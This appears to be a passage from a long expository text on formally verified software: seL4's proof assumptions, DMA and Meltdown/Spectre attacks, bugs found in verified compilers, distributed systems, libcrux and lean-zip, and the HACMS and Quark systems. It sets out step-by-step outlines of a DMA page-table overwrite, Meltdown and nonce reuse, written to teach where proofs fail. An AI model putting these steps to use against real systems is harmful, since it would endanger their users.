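The boot code is about 1,200 lines long. The main proof shows that each operation preserves the invariants if they held before it, so the boot code has to make them true initially. If it mistakenly gave the first program a capability to write to the kernel's own memory, that program could rewrite the kernel even if every later system call followed the specification exactly.

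The proof also assumes that the hardware works. A faulty memory chip, or radiation in space, could flip a bit in a table that controls access. Klein and colleagues saw a milder failure on a development board, which often delivered interrupts that the kernel had switched off. This can't happen in the formal model, so the code for handling such interrupts appeared useless. Removing it because of the proof would have made the real system worse.

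The proof also assumes that the code that clears the processor's caches is correct, though the team tests and reviews it. Caches are small stores of recently used information that save the processor from fetching it again. One holds address translations, which the processor uses to find a program's memory and check whether the program may use it. When the kernel takes memory away from a program, it must also clear the old translation. Otherwise, the processor may go on allowing access, just as Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about systems that remember earlier checks.

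The proof covers the kernel's use of virtual memory to keep programs apart. But the kernel's own reads and writes also go through address translation, while the proof treats the kernel's memory as a simple array. The team listed the conditions under which this is accurate and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle can't check whether the list is complete. If the team missed a condition, the kernel might write to a different part of memory from the one in the proof.

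The proof also depends on the logic and on Isabelle itself, but a separate program can recheck Isabelle's result, so the other assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble.

### How a driver can get around the kernel

Many devices read and write memory without going through the processor. This direct memory access (DMA) saves the processor from copying every byte, but it also creates an unguarded path around seL4.

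Suppose a network driver runs as an ordinary program. Its capabilities let it use the network card's control registers and a buffer at address 8000. The kernel keeps its page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach, at address 2000.

1. The driver tries to write to address 2000 itself. Its address space doesn't include that location, so the processor blocks the attempt.
2. The driver writes the number 2000 into the card's register for "put the next packet here". It has permission to use this register, and the processor treats 2000 as ordinary data.
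3. A packet arrives, and the card writes it to address 2000.

The packet has overwritten the page tables. An attacker who also sent the packet chose the new contents and can give the driver access to any memory. Karger and Schell did much the same when they forged a descriptor in Multics, but this attack needs no bug in the kernel.

The integrity theorem remains true because it covers what the processor does, and the card made the change. The theorem assumes that no device behaves this way, so the driver is part of the TCB even though it has no kernel privileges.

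An IOMMU, hardware that sits between devices and memory, can close this path by checking the addresses devices use, much as the processor checks a program's. If its tables let the card reach only the buffer at 8000, the IOMMU will block the write to 2000. Honeywell's SCOMP had a similar check in the 1980s.

But the IOMMU then becomes a trusted component, along with the kernel code that fills in its tables. No verified version of seL4 covers this code, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*. A system that uses an IOMMU is still probably much safer than one that trusts every driver.

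Without an IOMMU, somebody has to verify the driver, and the Foundation accepts this as a condition of the proof. It may be easier to let a small verified program control the card and check every address that a larger, unverified driver supplies. That program would do the same kind of job as the censor in Rushby's network device. Many cards read their addresses from a list in memory, so the program would also have to control that list to stop the driver from changing an address after the check.

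Designers can also do without DMA, as the builders of Rushby's SUE kernel did. The processor then has to move all the data itself, which is practical for a slow sensor but not for a fast network card.

### Spectre, Meltdown and time protection

The confidentiality proof assumes that its model of the hardware includes every way for information to pass between programs. The Foundation acknowledges that this assumption is false. The model has no clock, so it can't represent a program that learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

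In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that made this specialist concern a problem for most computers. Both exploit the way modern processors predict the outcome of a slow check and continue instead of waiting for it to finish. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches.

Meltdown uses those traces to read the kernel's memory:

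1. The attacker's program tries to read a secret byte that belongs to the kernel.
2. Before the processor has blocked the read, it runs the next few instructions using the byte. These load one of 256 locations in the attacker's own memory, chosen by the byte's value.
3. The processor blocks the read and discards the byte, but the chosen location stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 locations. The fast one reveals the byte.

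Meltdown works only if the kernel's memory appears in the attacker's address space, protected by a permission check. seL4 was designed that way, and its team had proved that the kernel's memory region appeared in every address space, because this spared the kernel from handling memory faults of its own. That property helped to show the kernel was correct, but it also made Meltdown possible on a vulnerable processor.

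Spectre instead makes the processor guess wrongly while running the victim's code. That code briefly reads the victim's secret in a way its programmer never intended, and the attacker recovers the secret from the cache. Like the confused deputy, the victim uses its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf.

The developers added defences against both attacks to the Intel version in release 9.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases*. That version has no confidentiality proof, so the attacks did not contradict one. The main Arm version does have one, and its processor, the Cortex-A9, was on Arm's list of designs vulnerable to Spectre. The theorem is still valid, but it only rules out leaks through what the model includes.

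Patching individual attacks leaves the next one open. In *Time Protection: The Missing OS Abstraction* (2019), Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser argued that a kernel should prevent programs from affecting each other's timing, just as it prevents them from changing each other's memory. They built a version of seL4 with four main measures:

- It divides the large shared cache by giving each group of programs memory that uses a different part of it.
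- It gives each group its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code would leave traces in the cache.
- When it switches groups, it resets the smaller caches and the records that the processor uses for guessing.
- It makes every switch take the same time, because the length of a reset can itself reveal what the previous group was doing.

Time protection stops a secret from passing between groups of programs, but not between programs in the same group. It also needs a processor that can fully reset its internal records, and the researchers found that common Arm and Intel processors provided no complete way to do this. In 2021, Nils Wistoff and colleagues reported that adding one reset instruction to a simple open-source RISC-V processor closed all five timing channels they tested.

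In 2023, Robert Sison and colleagues formally defined time protection and proved that it worked in a general model of an operating system. Nobody has yet completed such a proof for seL4's code, and the Foundation still lists timing channels as outside the confidentiality theorem.

### Which versions have the proof

People often call seL4 "verified" as if there were only one version. The proofs apply to particular configurations, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the processor:

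| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled code checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machine support | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | No |

The full set of 32-bit Arm proofs applies to one board, the Sabre Lite. For 64-bit Arm, the table follows *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025), which reported that the integrity proof was complete and confidentiality was next. The Foundation's list of configurations still shows the integrity proof as in progress. RISC-V International (2021) announced the check of the compiled RISC-V code, but the Foundation's list doesn't include it among the RISC-V configuration's properties.

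The Intel and RISC-V proofs also leave out the "fast path", a separate piece of code that speeds up the most common kinds of message. Users of those versions must either do without it or run unverified code. On 32-bit Arm, the team measured an unverified fast path at 224 processor cycles per message. When they tried to verify it, they found a few defects in rare cases, and fixing them raised the time to 259 cycles. Later improvements brought the verified version down to 227.

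All these proofs are for a kernel running on one processor core, although most modern processors have several. seL4 can run on multiple cores, but that version is unverified. If two cores can change the same data at once, the proof has to cover every order in which their actions might occur. The team is instead working on proofs for a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

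The proof is also unfinished for a version that uses capabilities to control processor time, so that a faulty program can't take more than its share. The team has proved the version's design but not its C code.

Even on a supported processor, changing a setting can produce a kernel that the proof doesn't cover. Before seL4 is compiled, a tool includes or removes pieces of C code according to the chosen settings, and Isabelle checks the proof only against the resulting code. Klein put the number of possible kernels at 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. His team is rewriting parts of the code so that one proof can cover several settings at once. By 2025, this work had helped extend verification from a few Arm boards to every Arm board that seL4 supports, but not yet to every combination of settings on them.

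## Since 2011: bugs found in verified software

The seL4 team's list of assumptions shows where a proof could fail, but not where verified programs fail in practice. Several groups have now tried hard to break such programs, starting with a compiler.

### Random programs and a verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

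One of the eleven was CompCert, the verified compiler that the seL4 team also tried. Its proof did not then cover all of the front end, the stage that reads the source code and works out the type of each value. Csmith produced a function that returned the result of this comparison:

*-1 <= (1 && x)*

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, the result of treating −1 as the unsigned 32-bit number 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in unverified front-end code. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

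Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for an offset, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert generated the instruction with an offset of −44,432. The model set no limit on the field because the developers expected the assembler, which runs after the compiler, to reject any value out of range. The assembler did reject it, so no faulty program was produced.

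A compiler's middle end rewrites a program to make it faster. Using about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert. This is strong evidence for the proof, because they had designed Csmith mainly to find such bugs. But the tests covered less of the C language than the proof does, because Csmith's programs contained no recursion or floating-point arithmetic.

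### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service survives if one crashes. The hard part is the protocol, the rules that keep the servers consistent when messages arrive late or a server disappears. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues hoped that proofs would raise the standard for such systems from "tested" to "correct".

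Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet and two similar research prototypes, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar stores data under named keys and guarantees that a client who sees the effect of an event can also see its cause.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the three systems. They read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and ran a fuzzer, a tool that subjects a program to random or faulty conditions, on the network and the disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs:

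| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The shim is the thin unverified layer that connects verified code to the operating system, the network and the disk. Nine of the eleven shim bugs could crash or hang a server, even though the software is meant to keep a service running. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

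One of Verdi's bugs needed only an ordinary network connection:

1. A client sends a request over TCP, the internet's usual method for reliable delivery. TCP delivers the bytes in order but doesn't promise to deliver them all at once.
2. The server's shim asks the operating system for whatever has arrived, and gets the first half of the request.
3. The shim's developers had assumed that one read returns one whole request, so the shim tries to decode the half as if it were complete. The decoding fails and the server crashes.

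The remedy is to collect the pieces until the request is complete.

A bug in Chapar returned wrong answers. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a simpler method that can lose a packet or deliver it twice. Each update listed the earlier updates it depended on, and a server applied it once those had arrived. The published algorithms behind this check assume a reliable network. On an unreliable one, the following can happen:

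1. Client A sets *key* to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and answers it by setting *key-effect* to "Reply".
3. The network delivers a second copy of the packet that set *key* to "NA". Everything this update depends on arrived long ago, so the server applies it again and overwrites "Request".
4. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA". C can see an answer to a request that no longer seems to exist.

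Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model describes. They were right about the theorem, but the shim they wrote didn't provide such a network.

Another crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. When a server fell behind, the leader called a function to list the entries it had missed. The function called itself once for each entry, and each call used more space on the stack. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack ran out and the leader crashed. The recovering server could then crash the next leader in the same way, and so on through the group. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim bug because the proof did not cover the underlying system's limited stack.

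IronFleet's tools had two bugs that together let the build program report success for a program that asserted a falsehood. The build program read only the first message in the verifier's report, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because the download contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They advise against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. They also urge care in generalising from three systems and 16 bugs. The study did not cover bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so their absence from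 the table is little evidence that none exist.

Their explanation for the empty first row is still convincing. A verified component breaks its specification only if its developers make a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. One mistake in the shim is enough to cause a failure.

### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. It implements ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, both designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

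Both sides accept some of the nine. On some ARM processors, libcrux used an unverified substitute for a missing hardware instruction, and the substitute passed its arguments incorrectly. This corrupted a hash function that both standards rely on, which produced wrong shared keys and invalid signatures, according to *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) in GitLab's security advisory database.

A fault in hpke-rs shows how a simple mistake can undo good cryptography. Each message needs a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), published by Kobeissi's firm, explains what went wrong:

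1. The library derived each nonce from a message counter, which it stored in 32 bits. The largest value the counter could hold was 4,294,967,295.
2. Before each message, the library checked whether the counter had reached the limit in the standard, 2^96 − 1. A 32-bit counter can never get there, so the check never stopped anything.
3. In the version of a program that developers test, Rust halts when a counter overflows. In the version they release, the counter returns to 0.
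4. The next message then has the same nonce as the first. An eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted messages so that the encryption cancels out, and anyone who can guess one text can read the other.

At 1,000 messages a second, this would take about 50 days with the same key. Most users would never reach that point, but a busy server with a long-lived connection might.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the early findings on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged the ARM fault, which he had introduced himself, and another in an unverified wrapper. He stressed that libcrux was a young library, that only some of its modules were verified and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

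Bhargavan also described the record of HACL\*, an older verified library now used in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found faults in the C stubs, which are unverified. The stubs are about 1,800 lines, alongside 245,000 lines of verified source. Cryspen's experience therefore fits the pattern in Kobeissi's count.

Kobeissi's firm replied with three faults inside the part that Cryspen described as verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen, begins with a rounding error in the specification of ML-KEM. The standard shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *x*, one multiplies by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and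 then drop the remainder:

*expand(x) = (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d*

The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down. That is the correct number for the shrinking step, which divides by 3,329. With *d* = 4, the specification expanded 0 to 1,664/16 = 104, when the answer should be 0.

The Rust code that people ran did the rounding correctly, so it did not match the specification. Any real attempt to prove that the two matched would have failed, but nobody noticed because the build settings made the prover accept that proof without checking it.

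The other two faults were similar. The encryption specification left out a required conversion that the running code performed. A lemma (a small theorem used in a larger proof) stated that certain 12-bit values always fit in one bit, and the default build skipped the check that would have rejected the lemma. A few days later, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported a fourth fault, in a model of a processor instruction.

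Part of the remaining dispute is about what "verified code" means. None of the four faults made the running code wrong, so Bhargavan's sentence still holds if the phrase means the Rust program, but not if it includes the specifications and proofs that make the code verified.

The more important disagreement is about what Cryspen checked. Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification again before the developers accept it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that turned on the checks for the slowest modules, although Cryspen's status page marked one of them, the serialization module, as fully verified. Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), a catalogue entry that reproduces the package's own description, also lists serialization as verified. On this evidence, Cryspen documented more verification than its build performed. But Kobeissi hasn't shown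 a case in which the prover checked a proof and the running code still broke its specification.

Symbolic Software reports that during the dispute Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Cryspen did credit the discoverer when it fixed two ML-DSA bugs in March 2026.

### The tool that translates the code

Cryspen's provers do not work on Rust directly. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F\*, a language designed for proofs, and the developers prove theorems about the translation. If the translation changes the program's meaning, the theorems are about a different program. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, examined hax and wrote five small programs to demonstrate its gaps. F\* fully accepted three of them, as Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports:

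- **A false assumption.** Developers can tell the prover to take a statement as true. The demonstration program sets a bit that it should clear, then tells the prover to assume that the bit is clear. From this contradiction the prover can derive anything, so every later check in the function succeeds.
- **An operation with no definition.** The ChaCha20 cipher rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F\* library declared that rotation takes two numbers and returns one, but not what the result is. A cipher that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would therefore pass the same proof.
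- **A difference between builds.** hax models arithmetic as it works in Rust's test builds, where an overflow stops the program. Release builds carry on with a wrong number, as the hpke-rs counter did. This matters only if some caller breaks the conditions under which the proof holds.

The missing definition is more worrying than a false assumption, which only the developer can introduce and which a reviewer can look for by searching the code for assumptions. It is also harder to excuse, because HACL\* already defines rotation in terms of simpler operations.

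The two programs that F\* did not fully accept contain "while" loops. To prove that such a loop ends, a developer supplies a measure, which is a number that gets smaller on every pass. If the developer supplies none, hax uses the constant 0, which can't get smaller. Kobeissi argues that nothing useful can then be proved about the loop. This would be serious for ML-DSA, whose signing procedure uses such a loop to discard signatures that could reveal the secret key.

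But Cryspen warns in a hax tutorial that the default measure "always fails". A developer who runs the prover should get an error, so the gap stays hidden only if the project skips the check. Symbolic Software replies that projects using hax do skip it for modules with these loops, and that fixing the default would take one line.

Some of the deeper problems arise because hax reads the Rust code so early in compilation. Symbolic Software recommended reading it at a later stage, as the tool Aeneas does. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) announces a new route to the Lean proof assistant that uses Aeneas. The F\* route still depends on the original translator.

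### A compression program proved correct in Lean

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved much of it correct in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. One of the main theorems covers any input smaller than a gigabyte:

*decompress(compress(data)) = data*

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI model Claude wouldn't know the program was verified, and let Claude attack it over a weekend. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105.8 million runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find two faults elsewhere, and a ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger either one.

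A ZIP file states the size of the compressed data it contains. The archive parser that reads this number in lean-zip had no proofs, and it didn't compare the number with the file's real size. If the stated size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first.

A slightly different number exposed a fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run:

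1. The file claims a size of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits.
2. The parser asks the runtime to read that many bytes.
3. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The sum is 2^64 + 23, which doesn't fit in 64 bits, so only 23 remains.
4. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, too few even for its own records, and then copies data from the file into memory beyond them.

A size check in the parser would have protected lean-zip from both faults, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime error, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026.

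The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the theorems probably explain only part of it. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language rules prevent most memory errors even without proofs. The tests provide less evidence about whether lean-zip always produces the right output.

### When the specification is wrong

The compression theorem would also hold if *compress* and *decompress* both returned their input unchanged, because decompressing would still produce the original data. lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format, so it doesn't rely on this theorem alone. But an overly weak specification is hard to notice, because correct programs satisfy it too.

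IronFleet's specification did not require the server to remove duplicate requests, although its code did remove them. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, and the server may receive both copies. If the request is to pay someone £100, the server should carry it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the removal of duplicates, and the verifier accepted the altered program.

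IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In their view, the property they had proved didn't include protection against duplicates, and the application running on top could provide it. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. An application developer who had read only that IronFleet was "proved correct" could easily have expected it to include that protection.

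A false specification, like the one for ML-KEM, is easier to catch if somebody runs the proof. If the code is right, the proof fails and the developers investigate. But they may instead write the code to match the mistake. This seems to have happened in HACL\*, because Bhargavan recalls that his team had to change code as well as proofs after finding the two errors in its specifications.

Mistakes in the model of the surrounding system are another kind, because proofs assume the model is correct. The fourth libcrux fault was in the definition of a processor's multiplication instruction. The definition took two numbers, *x* and *y*, but returned *x* times *x*. The same file stated several facts about the instruction without proof. One was that multiplying by zero gives zero, but under this definition 3 times 0 is 9.

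Symbolic Software's conclusion that every proof built on this file was unsound may be too strong. The developers had hidden the definition from the prover, so it used only the unproved facts, which described ordinary multiplication as the real processor performs it. What was proved could therefore still be true of the processor. But the prover could not detect the contradiction, and a later change that exposed the definition could have let it prove almost anything.

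### Would testing the trusted parts have been enough?

Fonseca and colleagues used their findings to build PK, a toolkit that tests only what surrounds the verified code. For Verdi, they connected small test programs directly to the shim and checked the properties the verified code relies on, such as messages arriving intact. Meanwhile, their fuzzer duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors from the operating system.

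To test a specification, PK disables random pieces of the program and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. PK took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to find the IronFleet omission, depending on which function the developers told it to alter. To test the verification tools, PK gives them programs they should reject.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers built it after finding them, so this isn't an estimate of how many unknown bugs it would catch. It does show that most of these faults were within reach of fairly simple tests. The same is true of many of the later cases:

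| Fault | Trusted part that failed | Would testing that part alone have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert's wrong comparison | Front end | Yes, random programs did |
| Verdi's half-read request | Shim | Yes, by splitting a request |
| Chapar's repeated update | Shim | Yes, by duplicating packets |
| IronFleet's false success | Build program | Yes, with a program that must fail |
| libcrux on ARM | Substitute for a hardware instruction | Yes, but only on a processor that uses it |
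| Repeated nonce in hpke-rs | Message counter | Yes, by starting the counter near its limit |
| ML-KEM rounding | Specification | Yes, by expanding zero |
| Lean memory error | Runtime | Yes, a five-line program triggers it |

Many of these tests require a condition that developers rarely encounter. Bhargavan had tested the ARM code, but only on modern machines that never used the faulty substitute. Routine tests don't send four billion messages, so someone has to think of the limit before they can test for it.

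Ordinary tests are also bad at finding a check that never rejects anything. An ML-DSA signature contains numbers that must stay below a limit, and a verifier must reject any signature that breaks this rule. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994, and the signature format can't hold a number above 131,072. libcrux used a limit of 262,066, so its check could never fail. Honest signers always stay below the correct limit, so a test that signs a message and verifies it will pass, and only a deliberately invalid signature reveals the fault.

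*Crucible*, an open-source test suite, now includes tests for this type of mistake. It has 78 tests for ML-KEM and 51 for ML-DSA, and its developers connected it to 15 implementations. These tests would not have exposed the error in the ML-KEM specification, because they check running code, and that code rounded correctly. Finding the error would have required running the specification itself on a few known values.

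PK's tests of the shim can't find Verdi's stack overflow either, because the verified code itself used up the memory. Fonseca and colleagues suggest running the verified components in tests and comparing the memory they use with what their developers expect. To catch this bug, such a test would have to let a server fall hundreds of thousands of requests behind before it recovers.

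## Since 2012: whole systems built on verified kernels

Testing can find mistakes in trusted code, and designers can also arrange a system so that less of its code has to be trusted. A verified kernel makes this possible, but designers still have to do the arranging. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues note that moving an existing system into a single virtual machine on seL4 adds no security, because an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can still do everything the old system could do.

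Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, list what a designer has to prove about the whole system:

1. The components start with the rights that the design gives them, and no others.
2. The kernel and the other trusted components behave as the policy requires.
3. The policy holds whatever the untrusted components do with their rights.

The mail agent's guarantee depended on a separate premise about every adapter. If a proof shows that the policy holds whatever the untrusted components do, even if they are malicious, those premises are unnecessary and nobody has to examine the components' code.

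### Four ways to stop trusting an adapter

Klein and colleagues illustrate the methods with a drone's mission computer. This computer runs a camera and passes commands from a ground station to a separate flight computer, which controls the motors. The main policy is that only genuine commands from the ground station may reach the flight computer.

The simplest method is isolation. The camera software runs on Linux and is far too large to verify, so the designers put it in its own virtual machine. The virtual machine can use the camera and the Wi-Fi hardware and send messages to one other component. It has no capability for the connection to the flight computer, so an attacker who controls Linux can't send commands over that connection.

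The kernel and the hardware remain trusted, including an IOMMU if a device can write directly to memory. The set-up is also trusted, because a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability could open an unguarded path. The component that receives the camera's messages must also check them, because isolation doesn't stop the camera software from sending false data.

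Isolation alone doesn't help if the adapter needs a dangerous right to do its job. Designers can then put a small filter on its only route to whatever they want to protect, as Rushby did with his censor. On the drone, every message for the flight computer passes through a component that discards anything without valid authentication. The filter, its keys and its rule stay in the TCB. The rule may also allow more than people expect. In their paper on the drone, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues assume that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that crashes the aircraft.

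If an adapter only carries data, the sender and receiver can encrypt and authenticate that data themselves. In one version of the design, the network software is ordinary unverified C code. An attacker who controls it can alter or invent packets, but can't make one that the receiver will accept as a command. The attacker can still drop or delay packets and observe their size and timing. The encryption code, the keys and the programs at both ends must still be trusted.

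If the agent encrypted its message so that only Maria could read it, the blind copy would be useless to the other firm. But encryption helps less when the adapter has to act on the data it carries. The mail adapter would still need to read Maria's address, and a payment adapter would need to read the amount.

The remaining method deals with the glue code that connects components. Suppose one component asks another to fly at height 50 and speed 10. The glue code packs these numbers into a message and unpacks them at the other end, and a mistake in it could swap them. CAmkES, a component framework for seL4, generates the glue code from a description of the components and their connections. It also generates the list of capabilities that each component should start with.

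A code generator would normally join the TCB, because a bug in it could change what the components do. CAmkES avoids this by generating a proof along with the code. For a call between components, the proof shows that calling the generated function has the same effect as calling the real function directly. Isabelle checks the proof, which should fail if the code is wrong. The description, Isabelle and any connections without such proofs remain trusted. When Klein and colleagues wrote, they had demonstrated the full process for only one kind of call.

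### HACMS

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested these ideas in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The air team worked on a quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots on board. According to Computerworld, the air project had US$18 million for four and a half years.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team of professional penetration testers first attacked the original vehicles. The team had six weeks with the source code and documentation. They told the quadcopter in mid-flight to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Cofer and colleagues report that the helicopter's original software was compromised within an hour because of configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

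The researchers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases. After the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but couldn't break in remotely.

For a harder test in the second phase, the researchers added a Linux virtual machine on seL4 to run the camera software, and gave the red team full administrator access to it. While the quadcopter was flying, the red team destroyed the camera application but couldn't escape from the virtual machine or disrupt the flight. Boeing's engineers configured the helicopter's software in a similar way, and it also withstood the test.

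In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB device attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

The evidence for the software varied greatly from part to part:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| seL4, on both mission computers | Proofs of correctness and isolation |
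| eChronos, the operating system on the quadcopter's flight computer | Formal verification |
| VxWorks, its counterpart on the helicopter | No formal verification |
| Flight and communication code in the Ivory language | Memory safety, but generally no proof of correctness |
| Helicopter's check that it stays inside a permitted area | Proof of correctness |
| Tool that built the final software | Mostly unverified, except for seL4 message code |
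| Linux and the camera software | None, so the designers isolated them |

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Much of the other high-assurance code was in Ivory, which rules out many errors that attackers exploit but doesn't stop a program from calculating the wrong height. Fisher and colleagues report a proof that the quadcopter drops every unauthenticated message. But Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the analysis of the whole design and the finished system was still informal.

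The red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The tests excluded hardware attacks and radio jamming, and the designers had no straightforward defence against someone who stole an authorised user's identity.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, so adding authentication alone would have stopped some of the first attacks. The quadcopter also passed its first test before it used seL4. The test with administrator access is much better evidence for the kernel, because the attackers began inside the machine and only had to defeat the kernel's isolation. Gernot Heiser (2021) reported that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the quadcopter, but a short public contest adds little evidence beyond six weeks of attacks by people who had the source code.

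### Quark, a browser with one proved gate

The aircraft combined several methods, so their effects are difficult to separate. Quark, a research browser from 2012, is a clearer case because its security depends mainly on one small program. *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*, by Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, describes the browser. The paper uses "shim" for the verified part, whereas the shims in Verdi and Chapar are unverified.

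Each Quark tab runs WebKit, the engine then used by Safari and Chrome, in a sandbox that cuts it off from the network, the disk and other tabs. To do anything outside the sandbox, the tab has to ask the browser's kernel, a small program that runs as an ordinary process. Suppose a user opens a tab for a news site, and a malicious page exploits a bug in WebKit to take control of that tab:

1. The tab asks the kernel for a connection to the user's bank. The kernel compares the bank's address with the site for which the user opened the tab, and refuses.
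2. The tab asks for the bank's cookies, the small records that identify a logged-in user. The kernel refuses for the same reason.
3. The tab asks the kernel to fetch a page from the bank. The kernel may agree, but it sends no cookies, so the bank returns only what it would show a stranger.

Jang and colleagues wrote the kernel in the proof assistant Coq and proved that it follows these rules. They also proved that the address bar always shows the right site and that one tab can't affect how the kernel treats another. Let *h1* and *h2* be two possible histories of the browser that both include a certain tab, and let *r* be a request from that tab. Then:

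*response(h1, r) = response(h2, r)*

The tab must be in front in both histories or in neither, and the equation leaves out which channel the kernel uses to reach the program that stores cookies. Because *h2* can be a history with no other tabs, the kernel responds as if the others did not exist. This property is related to noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined, but it covers only influence through the kernel, so two websites can still exchange information over the internet.

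The kernel has 859 lines of code and 4,383 lines of proofs, while WebKit has 969,109 lines of code. The whole project took about six person-months. Jang and colleagues could leave WebKit out of the TCB because their theorems don't cover how it behaves.

The theorems assume that WebKit can't get around the kernel. A tab that escaped its sandbox could reach the bank's cookies without going through the kernel, so complete mediation depends on the operating system and the sandbox, neither of which Jang and colleagues verified. They also had to trust the compiler, its runtime and 538 lines of code that carry out the kernel's basic operations.

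Quark's rules also allow some attacks. If an advertisement inside a page takes over the tab, it can steal that page's cookies, hide them in the address of a second page, and make the kernel fetch the second page. Preventing this would require the kernel to treat each part of a page as a separate component.

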